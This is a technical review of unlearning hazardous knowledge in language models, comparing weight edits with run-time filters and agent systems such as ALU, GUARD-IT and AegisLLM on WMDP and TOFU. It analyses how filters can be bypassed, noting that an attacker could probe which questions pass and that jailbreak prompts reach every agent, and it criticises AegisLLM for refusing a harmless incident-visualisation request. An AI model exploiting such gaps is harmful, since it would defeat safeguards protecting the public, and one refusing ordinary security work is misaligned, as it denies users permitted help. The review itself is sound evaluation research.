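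Much of this probably comes from tuning. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed gradient-based edits on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious facts. The training loss changed steadily in one direction, while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. A developer therefore can't tell from the loss when to stop, and settings that suit one model often fail on another. *UnlearningSoup* instead averages the weights of the original model and two edited versions, searching for the best mixture. On Zephyr-7B, applying this to BS-T, the strongest of the seven methods tested, lowered the combined biology and cyber score from 26.6 to 25.9 percent and raised MMLU from 52.6 to 54.1, compared with 58.5 for the unedited model. It took 63 percent less computing time than repeated tuning.

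## The case for filtering outside the model

The argument for filtering is that API users see only a model's answers, so a filter that reliably withheld the hazardous ones would protect the public as well as an edit that removed the knowledge from the weights. Setting up a filter can take a sentence of instructions instead of a forget set and a training run, and the owner can switch it off if it blocks the wrong things. Filtering also works when the operator cannot change the model's weights, such as when a company builds a product on somebody else's model.

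Thaker, Maurya and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). They argued that whether unlearning requires a change to the weights depends on whom the owner is defending against, though many researchers held that only such a change counted as "true" unlearning. If the original weights are already public, editing a later copy achieves little. If the weights have stayed private, users can reach only the outputs, which both filtering and editing can change. Editing had also not proved more robust than filtering, since other researchers had already recovered supposedly forgotten material from edited models.

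Their tests assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks ordinary questions about the forbidden subject but doesn't write prompts designed to break the defence or adjust later questions based on earlier replies. That assumption is reasonable for a customer who asks about someone's deleted personal data, which was the paper's main concern, but not for someone who wants a weapon. The results therefore show how well simple filters recognise a subject when nobody is trying to evade them.

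### Harry Potter and the fictitious authors

In the first test, Thaker and colleagues began each question with an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the series. The instruction halved the score of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better. Given only the instruction, GPT-4 showed less familiarity than any of the Llama-2 models, including the edited ones.

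However, the instruction lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense unrelated to Harry Potter, from 57.7 to 18.9 percent. Fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.7 percent.

The second test used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The one-line instruction had no effect. Thaker and colleagues instead had a second model check each answer and withhold it if it contained information about a forbidden author. GPT-4 withheld between 92 and 98 percent of the answers it should have, and correctly let through more than 99 percent of the permitted ones. Llama-2-7B performed much worse. With ten forbidden authors, it blocked nearly everything, and only 10 percent of the permitted questions got a correct answer. Training a small classifier on top of Llama-2-7B largely fixed this.

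A plain keyword search for the authors' names did about as well as GPT-4. Thaker and colleagues took this as a warning about TOFU, because a benchmark that a keyword search can pass isn't much use for comparing sophisticated methods.

### A filter that sees only a letter

This kind of filter fails on WMDP because the answer to each multiple-choice question is a single letter, which gives no indication of whether the question was hazardous. Thaker and colleagues therefore filtered the questions instead. They used Llama-2-7B to check first whether a question touched on subjects such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If Llama-2-7B classified the question as unsuitable, the system instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer.

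They also tried two alternatives: an instruction in every prompt to answer incorrectly if the query could help create a weapon, and a trained classifier. The table compares these with the published scores for RMU on Zephyr-7B. All figures except MT-Bench are percentages.

| Defence | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU | MMLU virology | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 7.33 |
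| Instruction in the prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 6.81 |
| Question filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 48.2 | 6.48 |
| Trained classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 6.45 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 7.10 |

The question filter removed about two-fifths of the biology margin above chance, and RMU removed more than four-fifths. But RMU also brought ordinary virology down to chance, while the filter cost it only four points. (The filter's lead in chemistry means little, because RMU did not target it.)

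The filter tests whether a question is too advanced for a college exam, which is a bit odd for this purpose. This criterion separates WMDP from MMLU quite well, but difficulty has no necessary connection with danger. The filter would flag a harmless question from a doctoral student and miss a dangerous but elementary one.

The classifier, trained on half of the WMDP questions, matched RMU on the biology questions in the other half. When the team trained it instead on the scientific papers in WMDP's forget set, it sorted the questions no better than chance. Thaker and colleagues defend training on the questions as realistic, since an operator can retrain the filter on real users' questions, but they are cautious about the result. RMU never trained on the benchmark's questions, so the comparison favours the classifier.

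They concluded that changing a question's format may call for a different filter, and that even a harmless restatement can complicate the case for checking outputs. A filter that would catch a written explanation has nothing to catch if someone restates the request as a multiple-choice question with four options. They inferred this from the two formats and did not test a model on the same questions in both.

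Thaker and colleagues proposed simple filters as baselines, not as a finished defence or a universal solution. They wrote that prompting "may not be a realistic strategy for competitive unlearning" on WMDP. If a sentence of instructions achieves most of what a compute-intensive edit does on some benchmark, then either the edit is weak or the benchmark can't measure what makes the edit better. They did see one practical advantage in filters, which can return a fixed refusal, whereas the edited models in their experiments were more likely to make something up.

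### Four agents and a list of names

In *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, Sanyal and Mandal (2025) deny that there is any "true way" to unlearn. They count unlearning as effective if the system leaks nothing about the forbidden subjects and is otherwise as capable as before, whatever method it uses. The operator gives their own system, Agentic LLM Unlearning (ALU), a list of target names or keywords and changes no weights.

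ALU handles a question in four stages. The *vanilla agent* answers it with no restrictions. The *AuditErase agent* reads the question, the answer and the list, and looks for direct or indirect references to any target. For each target it finds, it writes five new versions of the answer with the references cut or reworded. The *critic agent* scores every version from 1 to 5, considering both how completely the target has gone and how useful the answer still is. The *composer agent* takes the $j$ best versions and averages their scores $s_i$:

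$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{j}\sum_{i=1}^{j} s_i$$

If $\bar{S}$ is at least 4, the composer combines the best parts of those versions into a final answer. Otherwise the user gets a stock refusal. With $j = 3$, for example, top scores of 5, 5 and 4 average 4.7 and produce an answer, while scores of 4, 4 and 3 average 3.7 and produce a refusal.

An example from Sanyal and Mandal shows how rewriting can remove a target from an answer without refusing the question. With Hermione Granger on the target list, they asked how Viktor Krum enjoyed the Yule Ball, which he attended with her. A model that was only instructed to forget her still named her, while ALU described Krum's evening without mentioning her. A filter that could only block or pass answers would have had to refuse the question, even though the question never mentioned her.

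Sanyal and Mandal let the first agent answer freely, reasoning that a jailbreak works by persuading a model to ignore its restrictions, and this agent has none. The later agents judge the first agent's answer, but they also read the user's question, so a hostile prompt reaches them too. When the researchers removed the first agent and reran a TOFU test, leakage hardly changed and answers to permitted questions got slightly worse. This suggests that the first agent mainly improves answer quality.

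GPT-4o, a large proprietary model, was the critic in these experiments, regardless of which model answered the questions. Sanyal and Mandal chose it to get an unbiased and thorough evaluation. This makes it hard to tell how well a small model can filter its own answers with ALU, because a much stronger model checked them. It also weakens the claim that the system is self-contained. Thaker and colleagues had already pointed out that a hospital, for instance, couldn't send confidential text to an outside company's model for checking.

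### What produced ALU's WMDP scores

Sanyal and Mandal report these results for Llama-3 8B, in percent:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.6 | 43.2 | 48.6 | 58.9 |
| RMU | 29.7 | 28.4 | 47.2 | 57.8 |
| ALU | 26.3 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 57.6 |

ALU's three WMDP scores are all at chance, and its MMLU score has dropped by little more than a point. Taken at face value, these results beat every edit in the comparison. ALU works by rewriting prose, however, which is of little use when the answer is a single letter, so it handles multiple-choice questions differently. According to an appendix, when the AuditErase agent detects a target in one of these questions, the system skips the five rewrites, the GPT-4o critic and the composer, and asks a separate agent to pick an option at random.

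The scores therefore measure detection and nothing else. Suppose the original model's accuracy is $a$ and the system flags a share $f$ of the questions, which are neither easier nor harder than the rest. Its expected score is

$$(1 - f)\,a + 0.25\,f$$

With $a = 0.646$ in biology, a score of 0.263 implies a flag rate of about 97 percent. The same calculation gives nearly 100 percent for cyber and chemistry, and about 4 percent for MMLU. Those would be excellent flag rates, but they don't measure whether ALU's rewriting keeps hazardous knowledge out of a written answer.

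This also explains a regularity in the paper's largest experiment, which covers 31 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With ALU, every WMDP score falls between 21.9 and 28.1 percent, however much the underlying model knows. Choosing at random among four options would score about 25 percent with any model. The simple instruction to forget gave erratic results. It lowered the biology score from 69.6 to 29.7 percent on Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 77.8 to 76.1 percent on the larger Qwen2.5-72B. This goes against Thaker and colleagues' finding that bigger models follow such instructions better.

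The comparison with editing methods deserves little weight. The paper's figures for SCRUB and SSD on Llama-3 8B are within 0.3 points of Li and colleagues' figures for LLMU and SCRUB, respectively, on Zephyr-7B in biology, cyber and MMLU. Elsewhere, the paper gives the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B a starting biology score of 73.0 percent instead of 64.6. Some rows may be mislabeled or come from a different model.

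A better test of the design is Sanyal and Mandal's experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, which used open-ended chemistry questions based on WMDP. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. On forbidden questions, ALU reduced the overlap from 1 to 0, while the simple instruction left it at 0.27. But on questions that the system should have answered, ALU scored 0.56 and the instruction 0.61. ALU had scored 0.76 on the equivalent TOFU questions and 0.99 on questions about real historical people.

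Sanyal and Mandal checked the poor answers by hand and traced the problem to the subject matter. Their target list for chemistry included common elements such as sulphur and sodium, and the agents removed these, and sometimes elements that weren't on the list, from ordinary answers. A list of names works well for people, whose lives are fairly separate, but hazardous chemistry can't be separated this way because the same substances also appear in harmless chemistry. This problem wasn't apparent from the small drop in MMLU.

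### Steering the activations

Other run-time methods don't use agents. GUARD-IT, which Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, changes a model's activations while the model processes a question. Preparing it requires no training. The program sorts the forget set into clusters by topic, runs each cluster through the model, and stores the cluster's average activation at one layer. It also stores the average activation for the whole retain set at that layer.

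When a question arrives, a small separate text encoder compares its meaning with each cluster. If no cluster is similar enough, the model runs as usual. If one or more match, the program averages their stored activations and subtracts whatever part points in the same direction as the retain set's average. It then scales the remainder to a typical activation length, which gives a vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, and replaces the activation $\mathbf{h}$ with

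$$\mathbf{h}' = (\mathbf{h} - \alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h} - \alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Take a two-number activation $\mathbf{h} = (3, 4)$, whose length is 5, with $\hat{\mathbf{v}} = (0, 5)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. Subtracting gives $(3, 3)$, and stretching that back to length 5 gives about $(3.5, 3.5)$. The activation has turned away from the forbidden topic without getting longer or shorter. RMU, by contrast, lengthens activations.

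On Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT lowered the WMDP cyber score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent and MMLU from 58.9 to 58.1. Turani and colleagues tested only WMDP's cyber questions, after trying various layers and strengths to find a setting that suited the model. This score is still more informative than ALU's in one respect, because the answer letters came from the model itself, with altered activations, rather than from another program's guesses.

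Turani and colleagues compared steering with refusal in a control on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. They kept the same test for matching questions but responded to a match by instructing the model to decline. The model's output then had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.80 with the forgotten answers, against 0.50 with steering. They conclude that an instruction leaves the probability of the forgotten answer largely in place, whereas steering changes the computation behind it. That is true of an instruction, but the overlap of 0.80 also means that this very small model mostly ignored the request to decline, and a program that replaced the answer with a fixed refusal would have leaked none of it.

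GUARD-IT stores each request to forget as a set of vectors, which the owner can inspect, adjust or delete. Deleting them restores the original model. *Quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, can partly undo edits to those weights. GUARD-IT avoids this problem by taking its vectors from the quantized model itself. Because the knowledge stays in the weights, Turani and colleagues recommend the method only where the owner keeps the weights private.

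### Steering the choice of words

Contrastive decoding acts later still, on the scores for the next token. In *UCD* (2025), Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson use two small helper models. They fine-tune one on the forget set and the other on the retain set, and use the difference between them to correct the large model:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \log P(y \mid x) - \alpha\left[\log A_{\text{forget}}(y \mid x) - \log A_{\text{retain}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

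$P$ is the large model's probability for token $y$ after text $x$, and the two $A$ terms are the helpers' probabilities. Suppose the large model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6, the helper trained on the forget set gives it 0.5, and the other helper gives it 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, the term's new value is $0.6 \times 0.05/0.5 = 0.06$ before rescaling. ELM, the editing method with "novice" and "expert" openings, uses a similar formula as the target for training the model. Contrastive decoding applies the formula to every token as the model generates text and doesn't change the weights.

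If the helpers were full-size models, one identical to the original and the other retrained without the forget set, then $\alpha = 1$ would reproduce the retrained model exactly. Small helpers can replace them as long as the difference between the small helpers is roughly proportional to the difference between the full-size models. This can save a lot of memory. Suriyakumar and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-70B on four data-centre processors, whereas the leading editing methods ran out of memory on eight.

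They tested it on TOFU and on a benchmark of news articles, but not on WMDP, and it would be harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. The method works best with a helper that never learned the forbidden material. Such a helper is easy to get when the material concerns invented authors or news from after a model's training data ends. But the knowledge in WMDP overlaps heavily with ordinary pretraining text, as *ICCU* (2026) points out, so someone would have to pretrain a clean helper on filtered data. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that an edited model can serve as a substitute if the edit is good enough, but making one requires the editing that the method otherwise avoids. The helpers must also use the same tokenizer as the large model.

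The main advantage of agents over these methods is that they need only text. GUARD-IT needs access to activations and contrastive decoding needs the full set of token scores, so both suit the model's owner, while a customer can wrap ALU around a model that somebody else runs. Agents can also remove one name from an answer and keep the rest, but they need several model calls for each question. WMDP doesn't measure this rewriting, because a multiple-choice test rewards only recognising the subject, which may not require an elaborate system. GUARD-IT, tested on a different model, came within two points of ALU's cyber score with a text encoder of 22 million parameters used to select which questions to act on.

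## How AegisLLM's four agents handle a question

In *AegisLLM*, Cai, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that agents beat weight editing on WMDP. With their agents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 25 percent in biology and cybersecurity. Every edited version they tested was worse at suppressing WMDP knowledge, and none kept a higher MMLU score. They conclude that agents can suppress knowledge more precisely than weight editing can.

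Cai and colleagues presented the system at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Their main argument for agents is that attackers keep finding new methods after training ends, so a defence fixed during training goes out of date. An operator can reword an agent's instructions or add another agent without changing the model. They also expect several specialised checks to be harder to defeat than one.

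### A harmless request, step by step

AegisLLM has four agents. The *orchestrator* reads the question and decides whether it concerns a forbidden subject. If it does, the *deflector* replies to the user. Otherwise, the *responder* answers the question and the *evaluator* checks the answer.

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for good ways to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The orchestrator finds nothing forbidden in the request, marks it as safe and passes it to the responder. The responder is an ordinary language model given at most a mild instruction to avoid restricted subjects. It writes a detailed explanation of the Cyber Kill Chain, a well-known way of dividing an attack into stages.

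The evaluator checks this answer before the user sees it. It marks the answer as unsafe, on the grounds that spelling out the stages reveals sensitive information, and sends the question back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then uses this feedback to reclassify the question as unsafe and sends it to the deflector. The user sees only an apology and a statement that the system cannot provide information about security exploits or vulnerabilities.

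The loop catches questions that look innocent but draw a revealing answer, which a filter on questions alone would miss. This example of a leak is odd, though, because security teams use the Kill Chain to plan their defences and the user wanted help with a diagram. Cai and colleagues present the refusal as a success and suggest tuning the evaluator to catch answers like this one when they contain no dangerous keywords. An operator with customers in network security might well consider the refusal a mistake.

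The exchange takes four language-model calls, two of them by the orchestrator. The deflector adds none because it is a few lines of ordinary code. Cai and colleagues' general description allows it to return a cleaned-up reply, but the version they tested can only return a fixed refusal to a free-form question or pick a random option for a multiple-choice one, regardless of the question's subject.

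The evaluator also has almost nothing to check on multiple-choice questions. The responder answers with a single letter, and in the code that Cai and colleagues print, the evaluator's prompt contains that answer and the list of forbidden subjects but not the question, although they describe it as checking both question and answer. Single-letter answers are also why Thaker and colleagues filtered questions instead of answers on WMDP. AegisLLM's WMDP result therefore depends almost entirely on the orchestrator's first verdict, and the loop that makes the system more than a question filter has little effect.

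### What the orchestrator is told to block

The orchestrator's prompt lists forbidden subjects. The orchestrator must write out its reasoning before judging whether the user's input is "attempting to probe knowledge about this topic".

For the WMDP tests, Cai and colleagues took the list from a figure of the benchmark's categories in the WMDP paper. The list includes the six biology groups, the four stages of an intrusion, and "background knowledge" about cybersecurity. Its chemical entries range from sourcing and synthesis to deployment and avoiding detection, and also include "general knowledge" and "miscellaneous".

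The list names subjects without revealing dangerous facts, but it is effectively a list of the benchmark's topics. Some entries are also too vague to guide filtering. For example, an instruction to block "general knowledge" about chemical security doesn't specify where ordinary chemistry ends, so the boundary depends on the model.

The list also has a small copying error. "Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens" is one category in WMDP, but the list breaks it across two lines, so "Pathogens" looks like a separate subject, which taken literally would cover most of medical microbiology. Llama-3-8B treated it as a separate subject at least once, in reasoning printed by Cai and colleagues that includes "Pathogens" among the keywords that justify blocking a question.

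### Tuning the prompt automatically

The handwritten prompt let many WMDP questions through, so Cai and colleagues used an optimiser called MIPRO to search for a better one. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPRO, which is part of DSPy, a toolkit for building programs out of language-model calls. The search changes only the text of the prompt, not the model's weights.

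MIPRO varies two parts of the prompt: the wording of the instruction and the choice of worked examples, which are sample questions with their correct verdicts. It tries a version of the prompt on labelled questions and rewards correct verdicts. If all mistakes count equally, the score of a prompt $p$ on $n$ questions is its accuracy:

$$J(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_p(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

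Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its label (safe or unsafe), and $\hat{y}_p(x_i)$ is the orchestrator's verdict with prompt $p$. The bracket equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. If a prompt misses two WMDP questions and wrongly blocks one MMLU question in a batch of 25, its score is 22/25, or 0.88. A prompt that blocked everything would catch every WMDP question but score only about 0.5 on an evenly mixed batch, so the search can't succeed by making the orchestrator block more questions indiscriminately.

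Testing every combination of instruction and examples would take too many calls. MIPRO instead tests some combinations on small batches and fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that estimates with little computation how well the untested ones would score. These estimates help it choose what to test next. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that MIPRO beat the alternatives on five of seven test programs. Cai and colleagues describe the process in reinforcement learning terms, with edits to the prompt as actions and correct verdicts as rewards. But they say they chose this kind of search over full reinforcement learning because it needs less data.

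They gave the optimiser a random sample of 50 WMDP questions, labelled as related to the forbidden subjects, and 50 MMLU questions, labelled as unrelated. They used 20 of the questions for training and 80 for validation. In their abstract, they count only the 20 when they claim that AegisLLM achieves near-perfect unlearning with 20 training examples and fewer than 300 model calls. This slightly understates the labelled data used, because the validation questions needed labels too, and an optimiser normally uses such questions to choose between prompts. A hundred labelled questions is still very few, but they come from the same two benchmarks as the test, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar questions.

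Cai and colleagues print the tuned prompts for two models, and each prompt contains 16 worked examples. For Llama-3-8B, the new instruction has much the same meaning as the old one, so the examples probably account for most of the improvement. The examples are labeled by which benchmark the question came from, regardless of how dangerous it is. A question about how a phishing attack could happen is labeled safe because it is from MMLU, and a question about what a short program returns is labeled unsafe because WMDP has questions of that kind.

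Before tuning, the orchestrator, running on a small DeepSeek model, let through one of these code-reading questions because it was about programming. After tuning, it blocked the question, reasoning that analysing a function's behaviour "falls under the domain of cybersecurity". That rule is good for spotting WMDP questions, but it would also block a student's request for help with a homework exercise.

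One of Llama's worked examples is wrong. It labels a textbook question about cloning frogs as unsafe, on the grounds that genetic manipulation could have implications for bioweapons. The tuned prompt for the DeepSeek model contains the same question with the opposite label. Examples like this may partly explain why tuning made Llama block slightly more MMLU questions as well as more WMDP ones.

### The comparison with edited models

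Cai and colleagues use Llama-3-8B in their main comparison. "Prompting" and "filtering" are the simple defences from Thaker and colleagues. Every column except MT-Bench shows percentages.

| Method | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.2 | 70.8 | 63.1 | 7.99 |
| RMU | 48.3 | 28.3 | 57.5 | 7.19 |
| ELM | 33.1 | 29.9 | 55.5 | 7.45 |
| TAR | 39.1 | 27.7 | 48.2 | 0.67 |
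| Prompting | 26.9 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 4.53 |
| Filtering | 31.3 | 61.2 | 55.3 | 6.14 |
| AegisLLM | 24.4 | 25.4 | 58.4 | 7.57 |

AegisLLM has the lowest score on both WMDP subjects and the best MMLU and MT-Bench scores of any defence in the table. It lowered the chemistry score from 51.0 to 27.2 percent. Two other weight edits, gradient difference and a variant of RMU with extra training against attacks on its activations, also did worse than AegisLLM on every measure.

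AegisLLM's largest leads over the edited models are in cybersecurity, which the edits did not target. The edited models come from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and were trained to forget only biology, which is why RMU's cyber score is no lower than the base model's. AegisLLM leads RMU by about three points in biology and about one point on MMLU.

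Cai and colleagues also left representation rerouting out of this table, although they tested it against jailbreaks. It had the best overall result of the eight editing methods that Che and colleagues compared, scoring 26 percent in biology, 61 percent on MMLU and 7.6 on MT-Bench. Those scores come from separate tests, but they suggest that representation rerouting would have come close to AegisLLM in biology and might have damaged general knowledge less.

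AegisLLM and the older filter both use a language model to classify the question, but the older filter left biology at 61.2 percent. Its model judged whether a question suited a general college exam, whereas AegisLLM's orchestrator has a list of subjects. With that list, even the untuned prompt brought biology down to 32.0 percent. Much of the improvement over earlier filters therefore seems to come from telling the model what to look for, which does not require four agents.

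### Flag rates before and after tuning

Cai and colleagues also report how often the system flagged WMDP questions with four models, before and after the prompt search. The DeepSeek model is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, meaning its developers trained a small Llama model on the output of the much larger R1. All figures are percentages, and the average gives the three subjects equal weight.

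| Model | Cyber | Biology | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1 → 97.4 | 87.6 → 99.1 | 67.4 → 97.3 | 74.0 → 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (8B) | 83.5 → 96.3 | 81.1 → 91.1 | 91.9 → 93.1 | 85.5 → 93.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 68.4 → 94.8 | 97.1 → 92.8 | 97.5 → 98.0 | 87.7 → 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 → 81.3 | 71.9 → 91.3 | 83.5 → 96.4 | 68.1 → 89.6 |

These rates account for the accuracy scores almost completely. The formula that explained ALU's results, applied to Llama's tuned flag rates, predicts 25.4 percent in biology and 25.6 percent in cyber. The main comparison gives 25.4 and 24.4. (The table of flag rates comes with slightly different scores for the same model, 26.3 and 24.6, which is about as much variation as random letters would produce.)

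Cai and colleagues write that tuning improved performance across all the models, but Qwen's biology flag rate fell by more than four points, and its biology score rose from 25.2 to 29.2 percent. The small sample may explain this, since fifty random WMDP questions would include only about 17 on biology. A drop of four percentage points among 17 questions is less than one question, so the search could hardly have detected it.

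Surprisingly, GPT-4o flagged the fewest questions on average both before and after tuning. Even with the tuned prompt, it let through about 370 of the 1,987 cyber questions, or nearly one in five, while the much smaller Llama missed about 50. Many cyber questions only ask what a piece of code does, and a model that judged each question on its merits would have some reason to let those through, so GPT-4o isn't necessarily worse at recognising danger. The flag rate measures agreement with the benchmark's labels, and a small model given 16 examples can agree with them very closely.

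TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, uses free-form questions, and Cai and colleagues saw no need to tune the prompt for it. The responder was a Llama-2-7B model that had learned about the invented authors, and other models filled the other agents' roles. AegisLLM's advantage over a filter of the kind that Thaker and colleagues proposed was much larger when a weaker model filled those roles. With Llama-3-8B, AegisLLM flagged 97.1 percent of the questions it should have, and the filter flagged 59.4 percent. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 99.9 and 98.7 percent.

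### From a research idea to a paper

The idea behind AegisLLM came from a survey essay, *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, in which Ken Liu (2024) observed that models such as GPT-4 had become "smart enough to pretend to unlearn" when asked. Liu thought this might work as well as existing edits and liked that it needed no training. Liu also noted that an instruction to forget an obscure fact has to describe the fact, and the model may then leak the description.

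Liu submitted a fuller version of the idea to a Stanford study comparing research proposals by experts with those by a language model. Liu's proposal already had the four agents, with a "filterer" in place of the evaluator, and a simple program to choose random answer letters on WMDP. Its title described a system to "mimic" unlearning. Cai and colleagues later dropped that word and described their results as near-perfect unlearning, although the responder retains all its original knowledge.

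For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned proposals, some by experts and some by the model. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, which other experts then reviewed without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed the idea. Zikui Cai was one of the 43, and AegisLLM grew out of the project on Liu's idea.

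Reviewers gave the original proposal 4.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, below the average of 4.8 for the human proposals in the study. After the experiments, new reviewers gave it 7.0 for effectiveness, while the human average stayed at 4.8. Its overall score rose from 4.5 to 5.3, whereas most proposals' overall scores fell. These scores are the opinions of a few reviewers, and the paper they judged relied mainly on WMDP scores close to 25 percent.

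The short paper that Si and colleagues reproduce reports 24.6 percent in cyber, 26.3 in biology, 27.2 in chemistry, 58.4 on MMLU and 7.57 on MT-Bench. The last three figures reappear unchanged in AegisLLM's main comparison. The scores come from Llama-3-8B, which the short paper's results section names as the base model. Its breakdown by model also lists the same WMDP and MMLU scores under Llama-3-8B. The short paper describes each agent as a separate GPT-4 session, but this may be left over from Liu's proposal, which had suggested using GPT-4.

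GPT-4o did considerably worse in that breakdown, with 34.6 percent in cyber and 38.9 percent in biology. The short paper nevertheless reports that GPT-4o had the best trade-off between suppression and usefulness. In AegisLLM, GPT-4o's scores with a tuned prompt were better, at 29.6 percent in cyber and 27.0 percent in biology.

Some baseline scores also changed between the two versions. The simple filter scored 51.4 percent in biology and 1.93 on MT-Bench in the short paper, then 61.2 percent and 6.14 in AegisLLM. The same team ran both tests on the same model, so a simple filter's score evidently depends a good deal on its setup.

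## What a WMDP score near 25 percent shows

Papers on both approaches treat a WMDP score near 25 percent as success, but they disagree about what it shows. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in edited models, takes the score to show whether a model "has truly forgotten" the material. *EvoMU* (2026), another editing paper, says WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. *ICCU* describes it as a test of whether a model can be kept from disclosing dangerous information. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) counts an accuracy close to 0.25 as successful unlearning.

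Very different systems can score near 25 percent on WMDP. A model that never learned the facts has to guess. A model edited with RMU may still store the facts, but its activations turn to noise when the topic comes up, so the letter it picks has little to do with the question. It might pick A every time, which also scores about 25 percent if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. A model with all its knowledge intact scores about 25 percent if a filter recognises every question and returns a random letter, and switching off the filter would restore the full score.

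### How the flag rate determines a filter's score

The formula that explained ALU's scores applies to any filter that answers flagged questions at random. If the filter flags a share $f$ of the questions and the model behind it has an accuracy of $a$ percent, the expected score, in percent, is

$$S = 25f + a(1 - f)$$

Subtracting 25 from both sides gives

$$S - 25 = (1 - f)(a - 25)$$

If the flagged questions are about as hard for the model as the others, the filter reduces the model's margin above chance in proportion to the share of questions it flags, and no other property of the filter affects the score.

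AegisLLM's results with Llama-3-8B fit this well. Before Cai and colleagues tuned the prompt, the system flagged 67.1 percent of the cyber questions. The unprotected model answered 47.2 percent of the cyber questions correctly. Random letters for the flagged questions should contribute $0.671 \times 25 = 16.8$ points and the model's own answers to the rest $0.329 \times 47.2 = 15.5$, for a total of 32.3 percent. The reported score was 31.7 percent. The table below repeats the calculation for all three subjects, in percentages, using the scores that Cai and colleagues list beside the flag rates.

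| Subject and prompt | Flag rate | Predicted score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, before tuning | 67.1 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Cyber, after tuning | 97.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology, before tuning | 87.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Biology, after tuning | 99.1 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Chemistry, before tuning | 67.4 | 33.5 | 35.8 |
| Chemistry, after tuning | 97.3 | 25.7 | 27.2 |

Picking letters at random is alone enough to give these scores a standard error of about one point in biology and cyber and about two in chemistry, so chance could explain all of the gaps. AegisLLM's WMDP score measures how well the orchestrator recognises WMDP questions.

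The WMDP score isn't even a very sensitive measure of how many questions a filter flags. In cyber, flagging another one percent of the questions lowers Llama's expected score by only 0.22 points. A filter could miss about 90 more of the 1,987 questions and the expected score would rise by one point, which is no more than the standard error. The score can even rise when the filter flags more questions. With the distilled DeepSeek model, AegisLLM flagged 83.5 percent of the cyber questions before tuning and scored 24.7 percent. After tuning, it flagged 96.3 percent, about 250 more questions, and scored 25.4 percent.

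The likely reason is that the small model couldn't answer the questions that got through. The formula implies that its accuracy on them was about 23 percent before tuning. A stronger model behind the same filter would have answered many of them correctly. GPT-4o, for example, got about half of the 370 or so unflagged cyber questions right, according to the formula, even though its tuned score of 29.6 percent was close to chance. An attacker who found out which kinds of question get through could put them to an unimpaired model.

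The 25 percent floor also depends on how the filter responds. AegisLLM's deflector picks a letter at random on multiple-choice tests but refuses elsewhere. If it had refused here too, and the testers had marked refusals as wrong, the tuned system would have scored about 0.6 percent in biology and 1.2 percent in cyber. So 25 percent is a minimum only for a system that has to choose a letter, although Cai and colleagues call it the "theoretical minimum for complete knowledge suppression". Random answers give the system about the same score as a model without the hazardous knowledge, even though the responder has lost none of it.

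### The edited models in AegisLLM's comparison

AegisLLM was compared with edited models that Che and colleagues had trained to forget only biology, using 1,600 passages of at most 512 tokens each from WMDP's forget set. RMU's scores of 48.3 percent in cybersecurity and 52.2 percent in chemistry are therefore not failures of the method.

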